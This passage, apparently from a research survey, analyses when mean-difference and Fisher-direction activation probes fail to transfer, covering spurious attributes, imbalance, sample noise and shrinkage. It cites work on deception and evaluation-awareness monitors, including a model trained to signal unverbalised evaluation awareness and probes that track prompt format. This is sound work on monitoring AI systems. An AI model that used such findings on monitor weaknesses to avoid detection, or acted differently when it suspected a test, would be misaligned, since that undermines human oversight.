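Suppose the concept still adds *c* in the target data, but the attribute now has frequencies q₁ and q₀. Write dₛ for p₁ − p₀ and dₜ for q₁ − q₀. The gap between the target classes' mean scores, which is the numerator of the transfer formula, becomes

δₛ·δₜ = |*c*|² + (dₛ + dₜ) *c·v* + dₛdₜ|*v*|²

If *c* and *v* are at right angles, the middle term is zero and the sign of the last term depends on how the link has changed. If the link persists, dₜ has the same sign as dₛ and the attribute helps the probe. If it vanishes, dₜ is zero and only |*c*|² is left, while the attribute still adds noise to the scores. If it reverses at full strength, so that dₜ = −dₛ, the gap is |*c*|² − dₛ²|*v*|². This gap is negative, and the AUROC falls below 0.5, whenever the attribute contributed more than the concept to the source mean difference.

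Suppose the noise has variance 1 in every direction, *c* = (2, 0), *v* = (0, 3), and the attribute occurs in 90% of source positives and 10% of source negatives. The mean difference is then (2, 2.4). Within each class, the attribute adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.81 to the variance of the second coordinate, raising it from 1 to 1.81. On source data, the classes' mean scores differ by 9.76 and the within-class standard deviation is 3.80, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 2.57. After a full reversal, the gap is 4 − 5.76 = −1.76 and the ratio is −0.46. The table gives the resulting AUROCs. Its last column uses the mean difference fitted on data with the attribute balanced across classes, which is (2, 0).

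| Link in the target | Attribute's frequency in positives and negatives | Mean difference | Source Fisher direction | Mean difference from balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Vanishes | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reverses | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.92 |

These figures use the normal approximation, which is good enough here. When an attribute is either present or absent, each class's scores are a mixture of two normal distributions, and an exact calculation for the mean difference gives 0.95, 0.72 and 0.35.

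In the last row, the AUROC falls below 0.5 because in 81% of randomly drawn pairs of one positive and one negative, only the negative has the attribute. Relative to the negative in such a pair, the positive scores 4 points higher because of the concept but 7.2 points lower because of the attribute, so it has the higher score in only 23% of these pairs. Flipping the probe's sign would raise the AUROC from 0.37 to 0.63, but the probe would then mainly detect the attribute's absence.

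A change in covariance alone cannot produce this result. If source and target have the same class means, the gap between mean scores is |δₛ|² for the mean difference, which is positive, and the gap for the Fisher direction is positive too. An AUROC clearly below 0.5 on a reasonably large number of target texts therefore implies that the mean difference has changed. The most likely cause is an attribute whose link to the label has reversed, though a change in what the labels mean could have the same effect. If *v* points partly against *c*, the loss of that link can also be enough. Marks and Tegmark saw such a reversal when they trained probes to tell likely from unlikely text and tested them on true and false statements. The probes did worse than chance where true statements tended to be improbable, as with many negated statements.

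### Why the Fisher direction does better here

In the example, the Fisher direction divides the second component of the mean difference by that coordinate's within-class variance, which shrinks it from 2.4 to 2.4/1.81 = 1.33, while the first component stays at 2. The variance is larger along the second coordinate because one positive in ten lacks the attribute and one negative in ten has it, so the attribute varies within each class. Computing the Fisher direction doesn't require identifying or labeling the attribute.

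The same correction did harm in example A, where the class means held and the noise correlation reversed. So the two probes should fail in different circumstances:

- If the target data break the link between an attribute and the class, the Fisher direction should lose less than the mean difference.
- If the class means carry over and the correlations in the noise change, the mean difference should lose less than the Fisher direction.

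This is the main prediction to test against published results, because it can be used to distinguish the two kinds of shift. The test should compare each probe's drop from source to target, since the Fisher direction often starts higher. Real shifts may well combine both kinds, and the drops would then show only which one dominates.

The Fisher direction's advantage over the mean difference is negligible when *v* is small compared with the noise, though a small *v* does little damage anyway. The advantage also shrinks as the regularising term λ grows. With the frequencies in the example, a full reversal puts the mean difference below chance when *v* is longer than 2.5, and puts the Fisher direction below chance when *v* is longer than about 3.8.

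The most serious limit arises when the attribute is nearly constant within each class. With frequencies of 0.99 and 0.01, the mean difference scores 0.19 after a full reversal and the Fisher direction scores 0.21. With frequencies of 1 and 0, both directions are (2, 3) and both score 0.16. The source data then contain no examples in which the attribute and the class disagree, so no method that uses only those data and their labels can tell the attribute from the concept.

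Devbunova (2026) tested such a case in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, asking whether probes on Llama-3.1-8B detect that a prompt comes from a test of the model or only that it looks like a benchmark question. The usual training data pair benchmark questions with casual prompts from real users, so format and purpose coincide completely. Devbunova matched the two sets on length and trained a logistic probe on them. The probe classified as evaluations 94.5% of user prompts rewritten in benchmark format and none of the casually worded test prompts. On a target containing only those two groups, its AUROC could be at most 0.055. Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect, so the attribute responsible was format rather than formality.

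A mean-difference probe trained on the same data would have contained all of *v*, since p₁ − p₀ = 1. Balancing the data is the natural remedy, and it worked for the logistic probe. When Devbunova put all four combinations of format and purpose into the training data, the probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten user prompts and recognised every casual test prompt. Some doubt remains about what the probe had learned, because balancing the format did not balance the origin of the texts. All the user prompts came from one collection, ShareGPT, and all the casual test prompts came from a dialogue dataset called MuTual.

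### Why trained classifiers use spurious features

A probe trained to minimise its errors often relies on a spurious attribute even when the concept alone is enough to classify every example. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains this by two mechanisms, geometric skew and statistical skew. The paper studies linear classifiers on tasks where a stable feature predicts the label perfectly and a spurious feature, equal to +B or −B, agrees with the label with probability *p*.

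Geometric skew concerns the examples that are hardest to classify. A maximum-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. On images of digits, Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the required weights grow with the number of examples, probably because a larger sample contains harder ones. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the spurious feature for the majority of examples, where it agrees with the label, and the stable features only for the exceptions. Let *r* be the size of the stable-feature weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. With B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the weight on the spurious feature lies between 1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1. If *r* is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. If *r* is close to 1, the weight must be close to zero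 or negative.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, extend this result to probes on frozen activations. They consider the few examples nearest the boundary of a maximum-margin probe that uses only the concept's own features. If unrelated features separate those examples, a maximum-margin probe with access to all features will use the unrelated ones too, even when the concept's features alone would classify all the data correctly.

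Statistical skew comes from the first steps of gradient descent. When the weights are near zero, every example has about the same loss, so these steps move the weights along the average of *y·x*, where *y* is +1 or −1. The spurious component of that average is (2*p* − 1)B. Later steps can remove it, but very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues show that, without geometric skew, the ratio of the spurious part of the score to the stable part shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time, and that it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

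For classes of equal size, the average of *y·x* is (μ₁ − μ₀)/2, so a mean-difference probe points in the direction of the first step of gradient descent. Because no later steps correct it, the probe retains all of the statistical skew.

Geometric skew, by contrast, does not carry over, because the mean difference gives no extra weight to examples near the boundary. Kumar and colleagues' condition reduces to a simpler one, that an unrelated feature enters the mean difference exactly when its class averages differ. An experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues shows how much the two mechanisms can differ. They made two copies of every image, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that disagreed, then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating points leaves the maximum-margin classifier unchanged, though neural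 networks trained for a finite time relied more on the spurious feature. For a mean-difference probe, the same duplication raises dₛ from 0 to 0.82.

The lack of correction can reduce accuracy even on the source data. In the simplest task that Nagarajan and colleagues consider, the stable feature equals the label and the data has only four distinct points. A maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature at any *p* below 1. With *p* = 0.9, a mean-difference probe misclassifies the points where the spurious feature disagrees with the label when B exceeds about 1.12, although a perfect linear classifier exists.

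Trained probes are more vulnerable to spurious features in high dimension. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers with enough dimensions to fit any training example individually by using its noise. Such a classifier can rely on the spurious feature and memorise the exceptions to it, or rely on the true feature and memorise the examples where that feature is too noisy. Fitting with the smallest weights favours the option that needs less memorising, which is the spurious feature when exceptions are rare and the true feature is the noisier of the two. In an extreme case with fewer than one exception in 2,000, they prove that this classifier's error in the worst group is at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. A low-dimensional classifier trained with extra weight on the exceptions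 keeps that error below one quarter.

Logistic probes with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples are in much the same position. The mean difference cannot memorise examples in the same way, because a single example moves its class average by only 1/*n* of that example's deviation. Its dependence on the attribute also differs from a logistic probe's, because it is determined by the length of *v* and the difference in the attribute's frequency between the classes, regardless of how noisy the concept's own feature is.

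Sagawa and colleagues found that giving more weight to examples that break the spurious correlation fails in high dimensions, because a classifier that fits every example perfectly ends up at the same maximum-margin solution whatever the weights. Discarding examples until all groups were the same size worked. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, it reduced the worst group's error to 15.1% using only 3.4% of the data, compared with 25.6% for the best weighted classifier, which was a small one.

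Both remedies work for a mean difference, but weighting discards less data. It averages the activations separately in the four groups formed by class and attribute, subtracts the negative mean from the positive mean at each value of the attribute, and averages the two differences. In expectation, this gives exactly *c*. In the worked example, it lowers the source AUROC from 0.97 to 0.92, but the AUROC stays at 0.92 when the link vanishes or reverses. Weighting requires labels for the attribute and some texts in all four groups.

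There is evidence that deception probes pick up source-specific directions. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained logistic probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on reports written by a model that had traded on inside information. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706. They then restricted the probe to a few of the source data's principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Using target labels to help choose about 15 components raised the AUROC to 0.929, even though the weights were still trained only on source data. Choosing the components on which the source probe relied most gave no such gain. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe what each component distinguishes and judge whether that contrast would generalise. This method reached 0.881 without any target data, but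 only 0.662 on a dataset of deliberate underperformance. They did not test a mean-difference probe, which would share the problem only to the extent that the class means differ along the unhelpful components.

### Contrast pairs and matched data

Labelling every attribute is impossible, so many researchers build the data in pairs. A contrast pair is two texts that are alike except for the property of interest. The average difference within pairs equals the difference of the class averages, so pairing changes the data but not how the probe is calculated. Any attribute that the two texts in every pair share, including one that nobody thought of, is equally frequent in both classes, so *v* cancels.

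*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) computes each direction from about 50 pairs, using the same prompt template for both members of each pair. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic, which differ only in whether the wording suggests an evaluation or a real user.

The words that create the contrast occur in every positive example and no negative one, so they enter the mean difference in full, and neither pairing nor the Fisher correction can remove them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) addresses an obvious case, in which each pair consists of a question answered "Yes" and the same question answered "No". The method normalises the activations for the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that they no longer form two clusters, and then searches without labels for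 a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. When labels are available, making "Yes" the right answer half the time gives the same protection.

The problem is harder for evaluation awareness because the cue and the concept are difficult to separate. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer when it classifies a prompt as an evaluation. They then used directions fitted on the original model to predict the sign. Four of these were mean differences between contrasting evaluation and deployment prompts. When read just before the model began to reason, these four directions had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks, and all four were below 0.5 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

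Another mean difference did better, with a median AUROC of 0.661 and a score of 0.794 on WildChat. Donnelly and colleagues had fitted it on the original model's own reasoning, labelled by whether the model remarked on being tested. The method was the same, so the training data must account for much of the gap. A likely reason is that the contrasting prompts capture explicit talk of evaluation, whereas the modified model responds mainly to questions that look like test items. On WildChat, the one contrast direction with a reported confidence interval (0.44 to 0.51) is too close to chance to count as a reversal. That direction reached 0.931 on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, but every prompt there begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

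Cancellation also requires *v* to be the same in both classes. If the attribute adds *v*₁ to positives and *v*₀ to negatives, equal frequencies *p* still leave *p*(*v*₁ − *v*₀) in the mean difference. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) reports a result that looks like this. Adding the same irrelevant instruction, such as to interpret questions literally, to both members of each pair noticeably changed the accuracy of the resulting classifiers, though less systematically in some models. The instruction would have cancelled if it had moved both members equally. The classifiers were unsupervised rather than mean differences, but they used the same kind of pairs. To fix this, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes clustering the pairs by their average activation and normalising within each cluster before taking differences.

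Steering results give a similar reason for caution. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomised whether the desired answer was option A or B, which balanced the letter across the classes. On some datasets, the resulting vectors still steered the model more easily toward one letter than the other. This is weaker evidence about detection, because the preference may reflect how the model responds to steering more than what the vector contains.

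A prompt template can completely undo the benefit of pairing. Chat models use special markers around each turn, so if one class comes from chat logs with the markers and the other is raw text, the template appears in every example of one class and none of the other. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, measured the size of a similar effect by comparing chat models with the base models they were trained from. Such comparisons usually give the chat model formatted text and the base model raw text. Using the same template for both reduced the number of directions needed to describe the difference by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9 in three model families.

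Even with matched templates, the leading direction of the difference between the two models had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, because much of the change was common to harmful and harmless prompts. When Nakamura subtracted the average change on harmless prompts, the cosine rose to between 0.50 and 0.86. Nakamura compared two models, but the arithmetic is the same for two classes. A mean-difference probe does this subtraction automatically as long as both classes use the same template.

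## What class imbalance and small samples do

A real probe estimates the class averages from a limited number of texts, whereas the discussion so far has treated them as known. Positives are often scarce, because lies, attacks and other misbehaviour are rare or hard to collect. The resulting problems are usually called "class imbalance", a term that covers four separate effects. First, positives may be rarer in the target data than in the source data, which moves the best threshold. Second, they may be so rare in the target data that most alarms are false. Third, a training set with few positives gives a noisy estimate of their average. Fourth, some kinds of positive may be over-represented in training, which moves the average itself. Only the last two effects change the probe's direction.

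### The threshold under prior shift

Prior shift changes neither the AUROC nor the population mean difference. To see what it does to the threshold, suppose that both classes are Gaussian with covariance σ²I and that a share π of the target texts are positive. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a text with activation *x* is positive are

(|*x* − μ₀|² − |*x* − μ₁|²) / 2σ² + ln[π/(1 − π)]

Expanding the squares cancels |*x*|² and leaves

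δ·(*x* − *m*)/σ² + ln[π/(1 − π)]

where *m* is the midpoint of the two class averages. The text is more likely positive than negative when this is above zero, which means

δ·*x* > δ·*m* + σ² ln[(1 − π)/π]

When the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is the midpoint. For other covariances, the same calculation works on the scores alone if they are normally distributed with the same variance in both classes. In units of the score's within-class standard deviation, the threshold then moves up from the midpoint by ln[(1 − π)/π] divided by the signal-to-noise ratio.

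If a probe has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 and 0.1% of target texts are positive, the natural logarithm of the ratio of negatives to positives is 6.9. The threshold therefore moves up from the midpoint by 3.5 standard deviations. The positives' average is only 1 standard deviation above the midpoint, so the probe catches 0.7% of them. This threshold minimises the number of errors, but few operators want that. If a missed positive is *C* times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should subtract ln *C* from the logarithm. At *C* = 999 the two terms cancel and the midpoint is best again.

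Standard discriminant analysis takes π from the training set. Niyazi, Kammoun and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic Analysis of an Ensemble of Randomly Projected Linear Discriminants*, write the rule with ln(π₁/π₀) and estimate each prior by the class's share of the training examples. This is sensible if new data have the same class proportions. If a researcher chose the proportions, as with most probing datasets, they carry no information about the target, and π has to come from another source (a later section covers how to estimate it). A logistic probe has the same problem, because its constant *b* includes the training log-odds.

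### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a probe flags 90% of positives and 1% of negatives, and 0.1% of texts are positive. Out of 100,000 texts, 100 are positive, and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 negatives, so 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. On a balanced test set, about 99% of the alarms would be correct with the same probe and threshold.

For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% with recall still at 90%. If scores are normal with equal variances, this requires a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.4 instead of 3.6, or an AUROC of 0.999 instead of 0.995. Two probes with nearly identical scores on a balanced benchmark can therefore differ sixfold in the share of their alarms that are correct. Recall at a fixed, very low false positive rate is a more useful measure of a monitor than AUROC.

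### Noise in the estimated averages

The average of *n*₁ positives misses the true average by an error whose expected squared length is tr(Σ₁)/*n*₁, where the trace tr(Σ₁) is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. The errors of the two averages are independent, so

E|δ̂ − δ|² = tr(Σ₀)/*n*₀ + tr(Σ₁)/*n*₁

where δ̂ is the estimated mean difference. In a space of many dimensions this error is usually almost orthogonal to δ. The cosine between the estimated and the true direction is therefore about 1/√(1 + E|δ̂ − δ|²/|δ|²).

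The smaller class contributes most of the sum. The effective sample size, 4*n*₀*n*₁/(*n*₀ + *n*₁), is the size of the balanced training set that would give the same noise when the classes have equal covariance. The table assumes tr(Σ) is fifty times |δ|². Its AUROCs are for a round cloud in 200 dimensions, with variance 1 in each and |δ| = 2, where the true direction would have an AUROC of 0.92.

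| Negatives | Positives | Effective sample size | Cosine with the true direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 900 | 100 | 360 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 990 | 10 | 40 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

A thousand examples with only ten positives are about as informative as forty balanced ones. Discarding 980 negatives to balance the classes lowers the effective sample size. But adding negatives to a balanced set can at most double it, and most of that gain comes from the first few negatives per positive.

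Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found a similar pattern. They trained probes to detect spam emails from Gemma-2-9b activations and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B activations. The training sets had either equal numbers of both classes or a few positives with a large pool of negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for honesty). With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, averaged over the five best probes. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. These averages mix several kinds of trained probe, so the agreement with the formula is only rough. The near-zero gains could also mean the probes were already close to their ceiling.

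The benefit of extra email negatives did not clearly transfer to text messages. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the spam probes to texts, the extra negatives changed AUROC by +0.012 with few positives and by −0.011 with many, and recall at a 1% false positive rate fell in both cases. More negatives give a more accurate average for ordinary email, which helps with texts only if the same mean difference applies to them.

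#### When the variances are unequal

How much a cosine of 0.41 hurts the probe depends on which directions the error lies along. The score variance of the estimated direction is about δᵀΣδ + tr(Σ²)(1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁). The second term contains the square of Σ because the class averages are least accurate along the directions in which activations vary most, and errors along those directions also add the most noise to the scores.

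If half of the total variance in the 990/10 example lay along one direction unrelated to the concept, the cosine would be similar, but the AUROC would typically be about 0.55. The true mean difference would score 0.98. Dividing by even a rough estimate of the covariance would suppress that direction, so a covariance correction can help with both noisy averages and noisy activations.

#### A biased midpoint

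Imbalance also spoils the midpoint threshold, with no distribution shift at all. The threshold is ½(μ̂₁ − μ̂₀)·(μ̂₁ + μ̂₀), which equals ½(|μ̂₁|² − |μ̂₀|²). Noise lengthens each average, adding tr(Σ₁)/*n*₁ to the expected value of |μ̂₁|² and tr(Σ₀)/*n*₀ to that of |μ̂₀|². With equal class sizes and covariances the two additions cancel. When positives are rare, the threshold ends up too high by about

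½[tr(Σ₁)/*n*₁ − tr(Σ₀)/*n*₀]

In the row with 990 negatives and 10 positives, this excess is 9.9, but the classes' average scores differ by only 4 on new data. The probe catches about 5% of positives, compared with 66% when the threshold is at the true midpoint. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) derives a bound on the error rate with a matching term, proportional to the difference between the class sizes. This term lowers the bound for the larger class and raises it for the smaller one.

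Researchers can correct this by subtracting the excess, since the traces are easy to estimate, or by setting the threshold on examples not used to compute the averages. Otherwise, a researcher who looks only at accuracy could mistake a good direction for a useless one.

#### Wrong labels and class weights

Labelling errors do more damage when positives are rare. If 1% of texts are positive and an annotator mislabels a random 1% of each class, half of the texts labelled positive are negatives. The averages of the two labelled classes then differ by δ/2 instead of δ. The direction is still right on average, but the noise is twice as large relative to the signal, roughly the effect of having a quarter as many positives.

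Giving more weight to the rarer class is a common response to imbalance. It has no effect on a mean-difference direction, because multiplying the weight of every example in a class by the same number leaves the class average unchanged. It does change a logistic probe, and can make it worse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested class weighting on linear probes trained on heavily imbalanced data. Within a single language model, weighting changed AUROC by 0.004 or less. When the probes were transferred to other models, weighting lowered AUROC from 0.750 to 0.729 on the BeaverTails dataset and by 0.009 on Toxic-chat.

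### Subtypes within a class

A class is usually a mixture. Deceptive answers include flattery, cover-ups and sales talk, and each has its own average activation. If subtype *k* makes up a share *a*ₖ of the training positives and has average *m*ₖ, then

μ₁ = Σₖ *a*ₖ*m*ₖ

If subtype *k* makes up a share *a*ₖ of the training positives and has mean activation *m*ₖ, the positives' average is Σₖ*a*ₖ*m*ₖ (the Σ here is an ordinary sum). The makeup of the training set therefore determines each subtype's weight in the average. If the target shares are *b*ₖ instead, the average moves by Σₖ(*b*ₖ − *a*ₖ)*m*ₖ, even if the activations within each subtype are distributed as before. This is not a prior shift, because the distribution within the positive class has changed. The algebra is the same as for attribute frequencies, but each subtype is a genuine case of the property.

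Suppose the mean activation is (0, 0) for negatives, (3, 0) for flattering lies and (0, 3) for strategic lies, with noise of variance 1 in every direction. If 90% of the training lies are flattering, the mean difference is (2.7, 0.3). Its AUROC is 0.94 on lies in the same mix but falls to 0.63 if 90% of the target lies are strategic. The Fisher direction's AUROC falls less, from 0.96 to 0.80, because the mix of subtypes adds within-class variance, as a spurious attribute does, and the Fisher direction corrects for that variance.

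Averaging the two subtypes' means with equal weight gives (1.5, 1.5), which scores 0.93 on any mix of the two. Equal weighting barely lowers the score in this example, but it gives more weight to the rarer subtype, whose average is noisier. With 90 flattering lies and 10 strategic ones, the equally weighted average is only as precise as an ordinary average of 36 lies. Equal weighting also requires knowing what the subtypes are.

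Synthetic data can create the same problem. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails modelled on 1 to 10 real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real examples would have. Performance got worse when the positives were increased to ten or twenty times the original number.

The probe most like a mean difference performed much worse after heavy upsampling. It scores a text by its cosine similarity to the positive average minus its cosine similarity to the negative average, which amounts to a mean difference after rescaling both averages to length 1. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that repetitive synthetic texts shifted the class average. When there are twenty times as many positives as in the original data, 95% of them come from GPT-4o-mini, so their average reflects the spam that model generates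 more than spam in general.

Near-copies also add less information than the same number of independent texts. If each of 10 real emails has 19 variants, and the errors of any two texts in the same group of 20 have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 texts estimate the average about as precisely as 19 independent texts would.

### When to leave the covariance out

The Fisher direction requires an estimate of Σ, which has more than 8 million distinct entries in 4,096 dimensions. In *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, Bickel and Levina (2004) studied when it is better to ignore the correlations, comparing two rules for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. The first is the Fisher rule, which uses the pseudo-inverse of the sample covariance when an ordinary inverse does not exist. The second, the independence rule, uses only the variances,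 dividing each coordinate of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance. This rule is the mean-difference probe on standardised activations, up to a rescaling of the coordinates.

When the number of dimensions *p* grows faster than the number of examples *n*, the worst-case error of the Fisher rule provably tends to one half, the same as a coin toss. This happens because *n* examples show variation in fewer than *n* directions, and the pseudo-inverse of the estimated covariance discards the rest. If the true covariance is the identity, the remaining directions keep only about √(*n*/*p*) of the length of the estimated mean difference, or about 16% for 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions.

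The independence rule survives as long as *n* grows faster than the logarithm of *p*. Its worst-case error tends to

1 − Φ(*c*√K / (1 + K))

where *c* is the smallest allowed value of √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), the best achievable signal-to-noise ratio, and K is the largest possible ratio between the biggest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. With K = 1 the coordinates are uncorrelated and the rule is optimal. Bickel and Levina put K at roughly 30 for a set of leukaemia gene measurements. If *c* is 4, the best possible error is 2.3% and the bound at K = 30 is 24%. As K grows without limit, the bound rises to one half.

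This theory favours the standardised mean difference over an unregularised Fisher direction when examples are few and correlations are moderate. The guarantee is weak when a few shared directions carry much of the variance in the activations, because K is then large. A small ridge term λ also avoids the pseudo-inverse's failure, because it keeps the part of the mean difference that the pseudo-inverse discards.

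#### Noise that accumulates

Bickel and Levina assume that the class means become small in all but the early coordinates, so an estimator can shrink the rest towards zero. Fan and Fan drop that assumption and use ordinary averages. Each coordinate's average may be accurate, but the small errors add up over thousands of coordinates. Fan and Fan prove that the independence rule can then be no better than guessing in the worst case, unless the squared gap between the classes, in units of the within-class variances, is large compared with √(*p*/*n*).

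When the classes form round clouds with a true signal-to-noise ratio of 2, a probe that uses the true direction and a threshold at the midpoint misclassifies 16% of texts. A probe that uses a mean difference estimated from 50 examples per class in 4,096 dimensions misclassifies about 44%. If the true ratio is 6, the estimated direction still has a ratio of about 2.5 and an AUROC of 0.96. A small training set can therefore be enough for strongly represented concepts but not for weakly represented ones.

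Fan and Fan's result is not a reason to prefer the mean difference to the Fisher direction, because both use the same noisy averages. They propose ranking the coordinates by a two-sample *t*-statistic and keeping only the highest-ranked ones. This works if few coordinates carry the signal, which is doubtful for raw activations because a concept can lie along any direction.

Sparse autoencoders might supply better coordinates for a probe than raw activations do. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, using the last-token activations of Gemma-2-9B. They selected the 16 or 128 autoencoder features, out of thousands, whose averages differed most between the classes, and fitted a logistic probe on those. They compared this probe with five methods on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal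 components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network. None of these methods was a mean-difference probe, so the study is relevant to mean differences only because it used them to select features.

Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. For scarcity and imbalance, they used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset. Adding sparse probes to the candidates gave no meaningful improvement at any sample size or class ratio. Noisy labels make validation data unreliable, so there they compared a sparse probe directly with logistic regression, and the sparse probe did no better on average. Keeping few features should reduce accumulated noise, but that benefit evidently did not make up for the information lost.

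Selecting features also did not improve robustness. On eight datasets with shifted inputs, the sparse probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One selected feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on a French translation because it did not respond to the French phrase.

#### Shrinkage

Statisticians usually prefer shrinking the covariance estimate to discarding it. Jerome Friedman proposed this for discriminant analysis in 1989, and Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf later gave a formula for the amount. The shrunken estimate is

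(1 − γ)Σ̂ + γτI

where Σ̂ is the sample covariance, τ is its average variance per dimension, and γ lies between 0 and 1. This is the regularised family in another form, with λ = γτ/(1 − γ). At γ = 1 it gives the mean difference. The range of λ that worked best for Sadeghi and Becker corresponds to γ between 0.23 and 0.75.

Ledoit and Wolf choose γ to minimise the expected squared error of the estimated covariance matrix. The best value is *e*/(*e* + *r*), where *e* is the expected squared error of the sample covariance and *r* is the squared distance between the true covariance and the nearest multiple of the identity. When there are few examples or the true covariance is close to a multiple of the identity, γ approaches 1 and the direction approaches the mean difference.

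Shrinkage includes the mean difference as a special case, so with an ideal γ it could never do worse. The mean difference can do better only when the chosen γ is wrong for the task. That can easily happen because the formula chooses γ to make the matrix accurate. As Shen and Dong (2025) point out in *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization*, this does not directly optimize classification.

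*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) provides the closest test. Qu used text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) from three models on four classification tasks with 4 to 150 classes. He trained each classifier on 2, 3, 5 or 10 examples per class and averaged accuracy over ten random draws. For two classes, his nearest-centroid rule is exactly the mean-difference probe with a midpoint threshold. The table gives accuracy on a set of banking questions with 77 classes and 5 examples per class.

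| Embedding model | Dimensions | Nearest centroid | Fisher rule with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | Tuned logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 384 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.797 |
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 0.846 | 0.821 | 0.854 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 0.602 | 0.760 | 0.720 |
| E5-Mistral, reduced to 1,024 dimensions | 1,024 | 0.633 | 0.754 | 0.719 |

On E5-Mistral, the shrunken Fisher rule beat both nearest centroid and the logistic probe in all 16 combinations of task and sample size. Its average lead over nearest centroid was 7.1 percentage points. On BGE-large, it lost to nearest centroid in all 16. Judging only by the number of dimensions and examples, one would expect the opposite, because E5-Mistral has four times as many dimensions as BGE-large. Reducing E5-Mistral's embeddings to 1,024 dimensions barely changed the result. The shape of the covariance seems to matter more than its size,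 as K's role in Bickel and Levina's bound would suggest, though Qu did not measure the shape directly.

E5-Mistral is also the only one of the three built on a decoder, the type of text-generating network that most probing studies examine. One decoder-based model is weak evidence, and contrastive training has changed its embeddings, but it is still a reason to try shrinkage before choosing a plain mean difference, even with five examples per class.

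Qu's study also shows that a pseudo-inverse can remove exactly the subspace that contains the differences between the classes, as it did in several related discriminant methods. The remaining subspace was so arbitrary that changing the number of processor threads changed accuracy by up to 12 percentage points, and by 57 for one method. Replacing the pseudo-inverse with a ridge term removed this instability.

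A ridge term has to be tuned, however, and tiny samples provide little data for tuning. With two examples per class, every ridge value received the same cross-validation score in Qu's experiments, so they used a default. Kantamneni and colleagues had the same problem with their smallest training sets, where most methods had a perfect validation AUROC. The mean difference has no ridge term, and Ledoit and Wolf's formula sets γ without validation data, so these are the two practical options when there are only a handful of positives.

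## Controlled transfer tests on statements with known truth

Simple factual statements are convenient for testing probes because a researcher can write thousands of them, knows which are true, and decides what changes between source and target. At least five studies have fitted both mean-difference probes and other probes to such statements or similar data. The main prediction to test is that the mean difference loses less performance than the Fisher direction when the noise changes but the class means do not, and loses more when an attribute's correlation with truth in the source no longer holds in the target. Only two of the five studies tested the Fisher direction on shifted data.

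### Statements and their negations

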